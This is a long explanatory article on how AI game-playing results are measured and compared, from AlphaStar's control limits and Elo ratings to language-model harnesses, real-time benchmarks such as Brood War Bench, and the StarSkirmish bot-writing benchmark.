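A contest doesn't have to be completely fair to be informative, as long as its limits are public and its result is interpreted within them. AlphaStar's matches against TLO and MaNa showed that a program with a full view and very precise control could beat professionals, but didn't settle whether it could do so with a human player's view and control. Canaan and colleagues accept that such results have value, since later researchers often repeat them under less favourable conditions. They reject the further claim that success in any one game proves human-level intelligence.

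This reply works only if the limits are specific and the claim doesn't go beyond them. For example, "at most 22 different actions in any five seconds" can be checked in a replay, but "human-like reaction time" doesn't specify whether the delay is an average or a minimum, or whether it includes finding the target. A useful report also states what information the agent received, how it practiced, the game version and any banned characters or items.

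Madan suggests helping the human players instead of slowing the agent. People attempting records in old video games sometimes slow the game down and choose their inputs frame by frame. With such tools, a person would no longer lose because of slow hands, so the contest would compare strategy more directly. The method suits single-player games best. In StarCraft II, both sides would have to play in slow motion, and even at half speed an hour-long match would take two hours. The human players would also need time to learn strategies they could never physically carry out before.

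### Musk's League of Legends challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, wrote on X that he wanted to see whether Grok 5 could beat "the best human team" in 2026 at League of Legends, a game similar to Dota 2. He proposed two unusually strict limits, which *TLoL* (2025) reproduces. Grok could look at the monitor only through a camera, seeing no more detail than a person with 20/20 vision, and it could react and click no faster than a human. Musk added that Grok 5 was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*.

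Musk's post didn't name a team. Financial News reports that fans took him to mean T1, the South Korean team that had just won its third world championship in a row with Faker in its line-up, although IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* states that Musk chose T1. T1 accepted publicly, and Sheep Esports reports that Riot's co-founder Marc Merrill replied to Musk, "Let's Discuss". In December Faker said he believed his team could win.

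The match does not appear to have taken place. In April 2026 it still had no date, and Riot had made no official statement, according to IBTimes Australia. xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that the model was still unreleased on 7 December. T1 may also no longer be the obvious opponent, since *젠지와 BLG, 15일 오전 4시 월즈 결승 격돌…이기는 팀이 창단 첫 우승* (정, 2026) reports that Gen.G and the Chinese team BLG met in the 2026 world final.

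Musk's conditions would have removed the advantage OpenAI Five got from its data arrays but left several others. A person has 20/20 vision only near the centre of gaze, while a camera can show the whole monitor equally sharply. A limit on click rate doesn't limit accuracy, and AlphaStar's accuracy was a large part of the complaint about it. The post doesn't specify whether one model would control all five characters or how five copies would communicate.

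The amount of practice matters most for Musk's claim about reading instructions and experimenting. If Grok 5 won after reading a guide and playing a few hundred games, that would be a new kind of result. If it had first played thousands of years' worth of League of Legends, the result would resemble OpenAI Five's, with the added difficulty of playing through a camera.

### Bots, ladders, show matches and rosters

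The choice of opponent affects a result as much as the limits on the agent. Built-in bots are easy to use and always available, but papers need to state their exact level. StarCraft II has three levels that cheat. One sees the whole map, one collects extra resources, and the highest does both. An agent that beats the highest level has overcome both advantages, but its opponent still follows predictable rules. The level names can also mislead, because the strongest level that doesn't cheat is called "Elite" in the game's menus and "VeryHard" in the research interface.

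Human opponents need an equally exact description. Madan criticises a well-known set of Atari results that used one professional games tester as the human standard for every game. The tester scored 20,182 points in Seaquest. The record on a community site with strict reporting rules was 276,510, almost fourteen times as high. An agent could have scored several times as much as the tester and still been mediocre by the standards of serious players.

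A ranked ladder solves this problem by placing the agent among thousands of players. Matchmaking aims to pair players of similar strength, so a correctly rated player at any level wins about half their games. This makes the rating a much better measure of skill than the win rate. AlphaStar's Terran agent won only 18 of its 30 final games, yet its rating put it in the Grandmaster league.

Show matches provide stronger opponents but few games. If an agent wins each game with probability p, independently of the others, it wins n games in a row with probability pⁿ. The lowest p that gives a clean sweep at least a 5% chance is

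p = 0.05^(1/n).

The one-sided 95% lower bound on win rate is 55% for AlphaStar's 5–0 result against MaNa and 22% for OpenAI Five's 2–0 result against OG, so an agent that usually loses to OG could still win two games in a row. OpenAI Five's twelve straight wins against professional teams raise its bound to 78%, though this treats four different teams and a changing agent as the same. A long series also gives people time to adapt, as the professionals did against ROA-Star, while ladder opponents seldom meet an agent twice.

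A fixed roster is a set of opponents that stays the same for every agent tested. StarSkirmish, a benchmark for language models that write game-playing programs, uses one. Anyone can repeat the test later against identical opponents, which isn't possible with a ladder or a professional team. But developers can tune an agent to beat those particular opponents, so some should be kept secret or left out of training.

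### What an Elo rating means

Researchers often turn the results of many games into Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Suppose A leads by 200 points. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316. A's expected score is then 1 / 1.316 = 0.76, or 76% wins if there are no draws. A lead of 400 points gives 91%.

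After a game in which A actually scores S_A, the new rating is

R_A′ = R_A + K(S_A − E_A),

where K controls how fast ratings move. With K = 20 and a 200-point lead, A gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat. If A wins 76 of 100 games, its gains and losses cancel out at about 365 points each, apart from small shifts in the expected score along the way. If A wins more often than that, its rating rises. Researchers with a complete set of results usually skip these updates and calculate all the ratings together, choosing the values that fit the results best.

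The size of a very large rating lead depends on the few games the weaker player wins. If the weaker player wins one game in 100, the lead is about 800 points, but if they win one in 1,000, it is about 1,200. If they never win, the formula gives no finite lead.

Elo also describes each player's strength with a single number, which works badly when strategies beat one another in a cycle. In the earlier example, Stalkers beat Void Rays 80% of the time, and Void Rays beat Immortals and Immortals beat Stalkers just as often. If the field contains one player of each kind, all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts 50% for every match, which is wrong by 30 percentage points each time. If half the field builds Void Rays, the Stalker player rises to the top without having improved. Readers need a table of win rates for each pair of opponents to see this cycle.

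### Comparing scores from different years

Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating doesn't change the predicted match results, so researchers have to fix the scale somewhere, for example by giving a bot that never acts a rating of 0. AlphaStar's final version has a rating of 2,968 in AlphaStar Unplugged, while its Protoss agent reached 6,275 on Battle.net. These ratings use different scales and opponents, so the gap between them doesn't show an improvement.

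The same rating lead can imply different chances of winning on different scales. A 200-point lead gives a 76% chance in Elo but 64% under Vinyals and colleagues' approximation of Battle.net's system. An 80% chance requires a lead of about 241 points in Elo, 478 in the Battle.net approximation and 8.3 on the TrueSkill scale that OpenAI used.

Game updates make scores from different years even harder to compare, because an old agent may never have trained on the new rules. The field of human players changes too. StarCraft II's Grandmaster league admits only the top 200 players in a region, so reaching it depends on who else is playing that season. A system that reaches Grandmaster in 2026 hasn't necessarily matched AlphaStar, which reached it in 2019.

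If two agents from different years can't play each other on the same version of the game, researchers can compare them by testing both against the same frozen opponents. Suppose an agent from 2019 and an agent from 2026 are both rated 1,500, each within its own pool of opponents. If one unchanged bot is rated 1,000 in the older pool and 1,300 in the newer one, the older agent is expected to beat it 95% of the time and the newer agent 76%, so the older agent looks stronger despite the equal ratings. One bot's style may happen to suit one of the agents, so using several frozen opponents with different styles makes the comparison more reliable.

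## Language models that play in real time

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each trained on more than a human lifetime of play in one game. A language model such as GPT-6 or Claude has been trained on text about StarCraft, but not to play it. It takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, gives it tools and carries out its actions. A match tests whether a general model can understand a situation, plan and act before the situation changes.

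Acting in time is hard because language models are slow. AlphaStar needed 110 milliseconds to process what it saw. A language-model agent may call its model several times for one decision. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in simulated and physical worlds, puts the total delay at roughly

T ≈ N(t_model + t_tool + t_net),

where N is the number of calls and the three times are what the model, its tools and the network take per call. If a harness makes one call to summarise the game, one to plan and one to check the plan, and each takes 4 seconds, the command arrives after 12 seconds. StarCraft II updates about 270 times in that period. Some harnesses pause the game during the calls. Their scores measure what the model decides, but not whether it decides in time.

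### Scripts that fight the battles

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextStarCraft II, the first widely used harness, which leaves only the large decisions to the model. It describes the player's resources, units, buildings and research in text, along with any visible enemies. The model replies with commands such as training a Stalker or researching an upgrade, and scripts choose where buildings go and which enemies the army attacks. To reduce calls to the model, the harness condenses several observations into one summary, asks for several actions at once and queues them.

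The models played Protoss against the built-in Zerg bot at level 5 of 10. GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games, GPT-3.5 won 11, Gemini Pro won 5 and Claude 2.1 won 3. A small model trained on GPT-3.5's games played the matches against people, with ten games against each opponent. It lost every game to a professional and to a Grandmaster, and won every game against a beginner. The claim that it plays at Gold level is based on one Gold league player, against whom it won five of ten games.

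A newer system with a similar division of labour has beaten level 7, the strongest bot that doesn't cheat. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined two models and kept the game running while both worked. JEV, a fast model that picks from a list of options, chose the next command in a median of 0.42 seconds. GPT-6 Astra took about 28 seconds to write or revise a plan, which stayed in force until the next one was ready. The pair won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, and lost one at level 8, where the bot has extra vision. A winning game cost $3.71 on average, almost all of it for GPT-6 Astra.

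JEV alone failed to beat even level 2 in 20 minutes. A second base costs 400 minerals, and the harness listed only what the player could afford at that moment. JEV kept spending its minerals on cheaper things, so expanding never appeared among the options. With GPT-6 planning, the harness held back cheaper purchases until the player had 400 minerals. The researchers had also improved other parts of the harness, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from GPT-6's plans.

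The same pair did badly without scripts to control its units in combat, winning 7 of 105 small battles in which JEV chose every unit's action. Units often kept shooting when they should have stepped back, and healers repeatedly chose a unit that another healer was already treating.

### Giving the model more of the game

In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the scripts that handle the fighting. Their benchmark, SC2Arena, supports all three races and requires the model to name each unit and its target in a strict data format. Small models make many mistakes in this format, so the researchers divided the work. A planner writes a command in ordinary language, an executor translates it into the required format, and verifiers check both steps and send errors back for correction.

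With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the full system won 55% of its games against the level 7 bot. It won 40% without the planner, 37% without the verifiers, and 2% without either. The instructions also include a good deal of expert advice, such as a rule to start building an army at two and a half minutes because the enemy will attack at three. The researchers supplied this insight, which is useful against a bot that behaves predictably.

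Shen and colleagues compare their results with those from TextStarCraft II by matching the names of the bot's levels, but the two papers use those names differently. "Very Hard" is level 6 in the older paper and level 7 in theirs. Their system scored 85% at "Very Hard" to the older system's 8%, and it therefore seems to have done so against a stronger bot.

*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses Beyond All Reason, a free strategy game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft II. The model receives a map image and close-up views as well as a text description. It sorts its units into groups and plans each group's movements, while the game finds paths and picks targets. In full matches, the model makes decisions once per minute of game time, and the game pauses while it does so.

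The table gives win rates against the game's built-in players at three levels. The model is Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the eight tested, using the researchers' own harness. People played through the same interface.

| Format | Gemini, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | People, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100% / 43% / 30% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Two against two | 83% / 40% / 20% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
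| Three against four | 17% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% / 80% |
| Four players, each alone | 20% / 7% / 0% | 100% / 100% / 70% |

The game waited for Gemini to respond, so slow responses can't explain its failures. The interface didn't make winning impossible either, because people won most of their games with it. Gemini did worst in the formats with several opponents, where a player has to decide which threat to deal with first.

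TextCraft, the text-only strategy game by Artiles and colleagues, relies less on scripts. One model gives orders to its whole side on a 32 by 32 grid, including which enemy each soldier attacks. Both players submit their orders for a turn at the same time, and response time does not affect play. In the 18-model tournament, GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games, Claude Fable 5.1 won 82, Claude Opus 5 won 76 and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 4. Astra opened 93 games in much the same way, with an early push using one type of soldier, and won them all. Three of its four losses were to Fable, which built the unit that counters that soldier and used it well.

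Before the TextCraft tournament, the researchers tested each of the 18 models at different levels of reasoning effort, and 14 did best at the highest level. More reasoning has not helped as consistently in tests where the game keeps running while the model thinks.

### When the game does not wait

Yu (2026), in *LOLPlay*, tested three models in the real League of Legends client. The match keeps running while the model receives a screenshot and replies with mouse and keyboard actions. LOLPlay uses 36 tasks of 5 to 20 minutes rather than full matches, each with a different character. In one, the model must reach level 6, learn a particular ability and gain 350 points of maximum health. Ten tasks include enemy bots, all at beginner difficulty. Two people who had each played more than 200 matches showed that all 36 tasks were achievable.

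The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 9 of the 36 tasks. Across all 324 runs (three models at three levels of effort), 40 succeeded, 38 of them on tasks about collecting resources or developing the character. Five tasks required killing an enemy champion, and all 45 attempts at them failed. League of Legends is the game in which Elon Musk wanted Grok 5 to face the best human team, so these results give some idea of how far a general model that plays from the screen is from that level.

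At low effort, Astra took 7.5 seconds per response, made about 44 responses per task and completed 9 tasks. At high effort, it took 16.7 seconds per response, made 27 responses per task and completed 6. Each task was run only once, so the difference could be luck, but none of the three models did better at high effort than at low. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was faster, at 2.8 seconds per response at low effort, but completed only 2 tasks. In one recorded match, it kept clicking the wrong places in the shop.

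In one of Astra's runs, its character, Warwick, was fighting monsters when Astra received a screenshot and began a request that took 145 seconds. Warwick killed one of the monsters about three seconds into the request and died twelve seconds after that. When the answer arrived, Astra clicked on a spot where the fight had been, but the game was by then showing an inactivity warning there.

LOLPlay has no paused version, so it can't separate slow responses from poor decisions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, tested models with and without pauses in a small shooter they built. In its cooperative mode, four copies of a model collect coins under fire from gun turrets. The game either waits for every response or advances in fixed steps of 250 or 40 milliseconds. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for models with extended reasoning switched off.

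| Player | Median response time | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Handwritten bot | Under 0.1 ms | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game paused for each decision. When the game ran in real time, Gemini fell behind both the much smaller Qwen model and a simple handwritten bot. Agents trained for one shooter are fast enough to keep up. Pearce and Zhu's Counter-Strike agent chose an action 16 times a second, while Gemini managed about one every three seconds.

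Part of Gemini's fall comes from a rule in ROAR's harness that each action lasts one step, after which the character stands still until the next action arrives. Because Gemini took 3.2 seconds to respond, its characters acted in about one step out of 13 at the slower setting and one out of 81 at the faster one. If they had kept walking in the last chosen direction, they might have collected more coins or walked into more gunfire. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* notes that researchers rarely specify what a robot does while its model is reasoning. The survey recommends reporting whether the simulator pauses, how long each decision takes and how old the observation behind each action is.

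*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the previous command active while the model responds. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, uses six simple games, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, and scores progress from 0 to 100. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1 Sol, which took 19 seconds to respond, beat JEV, which took half a second, in five of the six. When the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.5 and JEV 13.5. The slower model therefore lost its lead even though characters did not stand still while waiting for its commands.

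*OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game during the model call, measures how long the model took, and then runs the game forward by that amount before applying the action, so the model's thinking time still counts. The measurement excludes delays from the network or a busy server, which would otherwise lower the model's score. This method works only if researchers can measure the model's thinking time separately from those delays.

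### Brood War Bench

Most of these tests pit models against bots or give them short tasks. *Brood War Bench* (Swerdlow, September 2026) reports 171 full matches between language models in StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the first StarCraft, which has the same three races as StarCraft II and plays much like it. Swerdlow had made a version that people could play only by instructing AI agents, and wanted to know how far the agents would get alone. Each competitor is a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code or Grok) running one model, in many cases at a set level of reasoning effort, and the game keeps running while the agents think.

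Each competitor in the published top ten played 18 games. That fits 19 competitors each playing all the others once, which would make 171 games in total (19 × 18 / 2). The last column, calculated from the wins and losses, gives the range of true win rates that fit each record.

| Competitor | Won–lost | Actions per minute | Cost per game | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 | 82–100% |
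| Codex, GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 | 67–97% |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 | 61–94% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 | 55–91% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 | 49–88% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 | 44–84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 10.5 | $20.78 | 44–84% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 | 39–80% |
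| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 9–9 | 23.8 | $0.42 | 29–71% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra, extra-high | 9–9 | 15.8 | $2.10 | 29–71% |

Swerdlow judged that no competitor, not even the one that won every game, played above beginner level. A beginner who built cannons beside the enemy's base, Swerdlow wrote, would beat them all. No such match took place, so this is Swerdlow's opinion, but the agents' play supports it. They delayed better technology and sent one or two basic soldiers at a time into defended bases. Codex often created separate helpers for the economy, production and the army, but they hardly communicated, so the army helper sent each new soldier straight into battle while the others planned a larger force. Fable was the most likely to build up an economy and advanced units, and won one game with flying Mutalisks. All the agents acted slowly. The top ten made 8 to 26 actions a minute,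 compared with 30 to 300 for people playing StarCraft II.

Older models tended to treat the game as if it were turn-based, and opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Codex's best trick exploited this delay by sending a single worker, a Probe, across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. This meant giving up only that worker's mining. A human player would deal with the Probe in a moment, but the opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds considering how to respond and gave their bases no orders in the meantime.

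The game logged as G043 is the most extreme case. In 43 minutes, Grok 4.6 at extra-high effort produced 11,138 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word), sent six batches of commands and never produced a combat unit. Time spent reasoning can't fully explain this, because even at 20 tokens a second it would have taken only about nine minutes. Swerdlow describes Grok's games as failures to keep observing and acting more than as bad strategy, which fits these numbers better.

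The table shows the tradeoff between thinking and acting more generally. Astra issued half as many actions at extra-high effort as at low effort, but won all its games instead of 14. Sol's records at three levels of effort differ by only two wins. Extra thinking may be less of a disadvantage here than in LOLPlay because the opponent is also a slow language model. For both models, a game at low effort cost at least twice as much as one at extra-high effort, which suggests that an agent that thinks briefly calls its model more often.

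### What 18 games can settle

The ranges in the table come from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for estimating a proportion from a small sample:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed win rate, n is the number of games, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. For Fable's 15 wins and 3 losses, p is 0.833 and n is 18, which gives 0.775 ± 0.167. Fable's true win rate against this field could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 94%.

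The undefeated Astra is very likely stronger than the two competitors with nine wins each, since the range for its win rate starts at 82% and theirs ends at 71%. The order from second to eighth place could easily change if Swerdlow ran the matches again. Results for individual pairings are even less certain, because each pair apparently met only once. In TextCraft, where each model played 100 games, Fable's range is narrower, at 73–88%. Estimating a win rate of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 games, which would cost about $3,000 for Fable's side alone at $12.24 per game.

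### Memory and lessons from past games

A language model has no memory of earlier matches unless the harness gives it a record of them, whereas a person who has lost to the same attack twice usually prepares for it. Notes made during a match have had different results from lessons carried over from earlier matches.

Keeping notes during a match helps models in some games but not in others. In TextCraft, a scratchpad for the model's own notes helped only 3 of the 18 models. In RTSGameBench, removing the memory reduced Gemini's wins against the level 2 bot from 13 in 30 games to 6. Models have less to remember in TextCraft, because its observations already list enemies seen earlier and when they were seen. RTSGameBench's memory records events during the minute between decisions, which the model would otherwise miss.

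Memory also takes time to use. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini a harness with memory and several reasoning steps, which raised its response time in ROAR from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. The harness improved Gemini's results considerably when the game waited for its response, but it barely helped at 250 milliseconds and made results worse at 40 milliseconds. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model run locally, still benefited at 250 milliseconds because its response time rose only from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

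Lessons prepared before the match avoid most of this delay. Artiles and colleagues had a stronger model read weaker models' games and write handbooks for them, which improved their play. To test whether reading the games mattered, they also had the stronger model write a handbook from the rules alone. Haiku won none of its games against Claude Sonnet 5 with this handbook, compared with 50% with the handbooks based on games. The rules-only handbook gave cautious general advice, such as expanding only when it was safe. The others all prescribed one concrete plan, with six to eight workers and a barracks at about turn 20.

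Pan and colleagues found something similar under a running clock. They had Sol, the slow model, study JEV's failures between games, try out corrections in paused games and write short instructions. Two rounds of this raised JEV's average from 13.5 to 24.2, with no calls to Sol during play. Instructions that Sol wrote from the failures alone, without trying anything out, brought no improvement. (A model can also prepare by writing the whole playing program in advance, which the next section covers.)

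Training on past games also works if the games are good. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen on selected moves from winning games and raised its win rate at level 6 from 55% to 72%. In TextStarCraft II, a model trained on all of GPT-3.5's games won 28 of 100, and one trained only on the quarter of wins with the best economic management won 54.

The results in Wu and Hu (2025), *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, are harder to interpret. Their agent, EpicStar, plays through TextStarCraft II by finding similar moments in past winning games and repeating what the winner did, and it only occasionally asks the model for new actions. With GPT-4 Turbo, it won 75% of 20 games at level 5, compared with 60% in the original paper, and used about a seventh as many tokens. The difference is only three games, and the maps were not the same. The winning games in its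 memory also came from a handwritten bot that had beaten levels 6 and 7, so the agent was copying a stronger player more than learning from its own experience.

### Is it the model or the harness?

There is good evidence that such tests measure the harness as well as the model. In TextStarCraft II, GPT-3.5 won none of its games at level 5 with a simple prompt and 50% with one that led it through analysis and planning. Kim and colleagues ran Gemini 3.7 Flash with four harnesses, and it won 17%, 43%, 80% or 100% of the easiest duels, depending on the harness. With the best harness, eight models had win rates from 20% to 100%, so changing the harness made as much difference in that test as changing the model.

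Researchers usually respond by giving every model the same harness. TextCraft does this, providing the rules but no strategic hints, and win rates still range from 4% to 96%. Artiles and colleagues also tested whether weak models were misreading the text. They asked nine models, ranked from first place to last, 200 questions about real game situations, and each model answered at least 96% correctly. The gap between Astra and Haiku must therefore come mostly from how they use the information.

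This answers the objection for comparisons between models, though a shared harness may still suit one model better than another. Even with a shared harness, a poor score doesn't show that a model can't play a game, because better tools might raise it. Gemini's 17% would have looked like a clear failure if Kim and colleagues had tried only that harness.

Good scores need to be checked differently, by running the harness without the model. Wu and Hu came close to this when they removed the step that gets new actions from the model, leaving EpicStar to rely on the recorded games. It still won 60% of games at level 5, as many as GPT-4 Turbo had won in the original TextStarCraft II tests. With GPT-4o mini supplying new actions, it won 67.5%. The model's contribution was clearer at level 6, where it raised the win rate from 17.5% to 30%.

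## Language models that write the playing program

A language model can also play StarCraft by writing a program, called a bot, that plays the match without further help from the model. People have written StarCraft bots for years, so a model's bot can play against theirs.

A language model that writes a bot doesn't have to react in real time or interpret images of the game, as it would in live play. In Swerdlow's Brood War Bench, some models lost because the game carried on while they were thinking. A finished bot can apply its rules on every frame, 24 times a second, however slow the model that wrote it is. It also receives the game state as data, although the fog of war still hides enemies.

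In exchange, the model has to be a good software engineer and learn from practice games. Its code must compile, run through a long match without crashing and handle situations the model never saw. In Brood War Bench, for example, Codex sent a lone Probe to harass its opponents' workers. A model playing live can think about how to respond, though slowly, but a bot needs a rule written in advance, such as sending one worker after the Probe while the rest keep mining. If the model didn't foresee the attack, it has to discover the problem in a practice game, work out from the log what went wrong and change the code without breaking something else.

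LLM Skirmish, a benchmark published in February 2026, tests models this way in another real-time strategy game. Its tournaments have five rounds, and the models can rewrite their code between rounds. Its makers were struck by a "weird disconnect" in models that can write a whole software project in one attempt but get stuck in an early cave in Pokémon Red. StarSkirmish applies the approach to StarCraft: Brood War, where a model's bot plays against bots that human programmers have improved over many years.

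### The human-written bots

Blizzard built a research interface for StarCraft II but not for Brood War, so volunteers wrote one. The Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI) lets a bot read the positions and health of the units its side can see and give orders on every frame. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues trace academic research on the game to BWAPI's release.

In 2010 AIIDE, an academic conference on AI and digital entertainment, held its first StarCraft tournament, which a bot called Overmind won. The runner-up, krasi0, lost only to Overmind. It built bunkers, tanks and missile turrets for defence, then besieged the enemy base once it had enough mechanical units. AIIDE has held the tournament every year since, and another conference, IEEE CoG, has run one too. Entrants there have used reinforcement learning as well as older methods, such as potential fields, which pull units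 towards targets and push them away from threats. The website BASIL also ranks bots by running matches between them continuously.

Many bots decide whether to fight by running a combat simulator, which plays out the battle between the units on both sides under simplified rules. They attack if they expect to win and retreat if they don't. *StarCraft bots*, an overview of the field, suggests that the same tool could help with other decisions, such as whether workers should keep mining during an attack or join the defence.

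Speed alone didn't make these bots strong. In 2017 Song, one of the world's best players, beat four of them in a total of less than 27 minutes, according to Slashdot's *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft*. One of the bots reached 19,000 actions per minute, while most professionals manage a few hundred. Language models today have to beat newer bots, and the three strongest in StarSkirmish are Stardust (written by Bruce Nielsen in 2020), PurpleWave and BananaBrain.

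Bot programmers often build on each other's code. The bot Steamhammer descends from the University of Alberta's UAlbertaBot, whose open-source licence permits this, and its project page, *Steamhammer*, recommends it as a starting point for new C++ bots. Locutus, a strong Protoss bot, began as a modified copy of Steamhammer. A benchmark meant to measure a model's own work therefore has to set a stricter rule on code reuse than bot programmers follow.

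### One hour to write a bot

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The model starts with a skeleton bot that only mines minerals. It also gets the source code of three simple demonstration bots and two standard libraries: the combat simulator FAP and the map analyser BWEM.

The model can compile its bot, start practice games, and read a summary and transcript of each game and any log the bot has written. The practice opponents come in five tiers. Tier D contains the three demonstration bots, and tiers C and B each contain three mid-ranked human-written bots. Tier A contains Locutus and BananaBrain, and tier S contains Stardust and PurpleWave. When the hour ends, the harness collects whatever is in the bot's folder. A model that tries a large change in the last few minutes and can't get it to compile may have no working bot to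 enter.

All games are Protoss against Protoss, played on three maps. They run on OpenBW, an open-source reimplementation of the Brood War engine. A side wins by destroying all its opponent's buildings. If neither side has done this after 60 minutes, the side with the higher score for killing units and destroying buildings wins. Each model goes through the whole hour five times from the beginning, and its score is the average score of the five resulting bots.

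### What changed between the two versions

The first version appeared on 26 September 2026, and McPheeters replaced it less than three weeks later. No newer version appears to have followed by early December. The table compares the two versions, using the descriptions in version 0.2 and in McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*. The game counts are calculated from the tournament rules.

| | Version 0.1 (26 September) | Version 0.2 (15 October) |
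|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 9 |
| Harness | The same third-party harness for every model | Each developer's own coding tool, such as Codex or Claude Code |
| Reasoning effort | High | The highest each model offers |
| Fixed opponents | 9 competitive human-written bots, 3 demonstration bots | 10 competitive human-written bots, 3 demonstration bots |
| Games per bot against fixed opponents | 72 | 234 |
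| Games per bot against other models' bots and its own model's other bots | 294 | None |
| Score | Expected win rate calculated from Elo, then rescaled | Actual win rate |

Version 0.1 ran all the models in the same harness, which made them easier to compare. Using each developer's own tool shows what a customer would get, but a high score may partly reflect the quality of the tool. The change in reasoning effort could help or hurt, because thinking longer may lead a model to write better code but uses up more of its hour and may leave time for fewer practice games.

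Version 0.1's score took two steps. McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games at once and averaged the ratings of a model's five bots. If that average is R, the Elo formula gives the expected win rate against each of the twelve fixed opponents, and G(R) is the average of those twelve. The score was then

100 × (G(R) − G(weakest)) / (G(Stardust) − G(weakest)),

where "weakest" is the rating of the worst demonstration bot. Stardust therefore scored 100 and the worst demonstration bot 0. Suppose their expected win rates were 90% and 20%, and a model's was 48%. The model would score 100 × 28/70 = 40. Under version 0.2's rule, the same win rate gives a score of 48, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

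The old method was weak because about 80% of a bot's games were against other language models' bots. A bot that was unusually good at beating those would get a high rating, and the formula would credit it with wins over Stardust that it might never achieve. Ratings could also shift when new models joined.

McPheeters gives more practical reasons for the change. When every bot plays the same fixed opponents, all the games can run in parallel, and a new model can join without the other bots having to play again. Fixed opponents also make it easier to compare one generation of models with the next.

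A model can tune its bot to beat fixed opponents, and version 0.2 makes this easier because every opponent in the test is also available for practice. In version 0.1, most games were against bots the model had never faced. McPheeters could withhold two or three human-written bots from practice and report the results against them separately.

McPheeters and a company called Good Start Labs also offer StarSkirmish as an environment for reinforcement learning. A model trained there could have practised the task for far more than an hour before the test began, so anyone publishing future results needs to state whether the model's developer has used it.

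### The ranking and how firm it is

In version 0.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied for first place, and they and GPT-6 Sol were well ahead of the other seven models. In version 0.2, Astra is clearly first, and GPT-6.1 Sol is second and costs just over a tenth as much per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 follow with scores between 37 and 39. Meta's Muse Wonder Full is seventh, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are the others in the lower half.

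Opus fell from a tie for first to a tie for third, but the harness, reasoning effort, opponents and scoring also changed. Any of these changes could explain the drop, so it doesn't show that Opus became worse at the task.

A score of 38 also overstates how competitive a bot is, because three of the thirteen opponents are demonstration bots whose code the model can read. A bot that beat those three every time and lost every other game would score 23. A bot that scored 38 and won every game against the demonstration bots would have won only about 19% of its games against the ten competitive ones.

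Across five runs each, Gemini's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for Astra and 8 for Opus. Five equally good bots playing 234 games each would typically be spread over 5 to 8 points by chance. The spreads for Astra and Opus are only slightly larger than that, but Gemini wrote much better bots in some runs than in others. Its average could easily move by three or four points if McPheeters repeated the five runs, so the order of the three tied models means little.

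Human programmers are still far ahead. Astra's bots won 7% of their games against the human-written bots Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, or about 19 of 270. No other model did better. The hour limit explains part of the gap, since the human programmers have had years to work on their bots. McPheeters wrote in September that the best models now benefit considerably from working for longer than an hour, and planned versions with more time.

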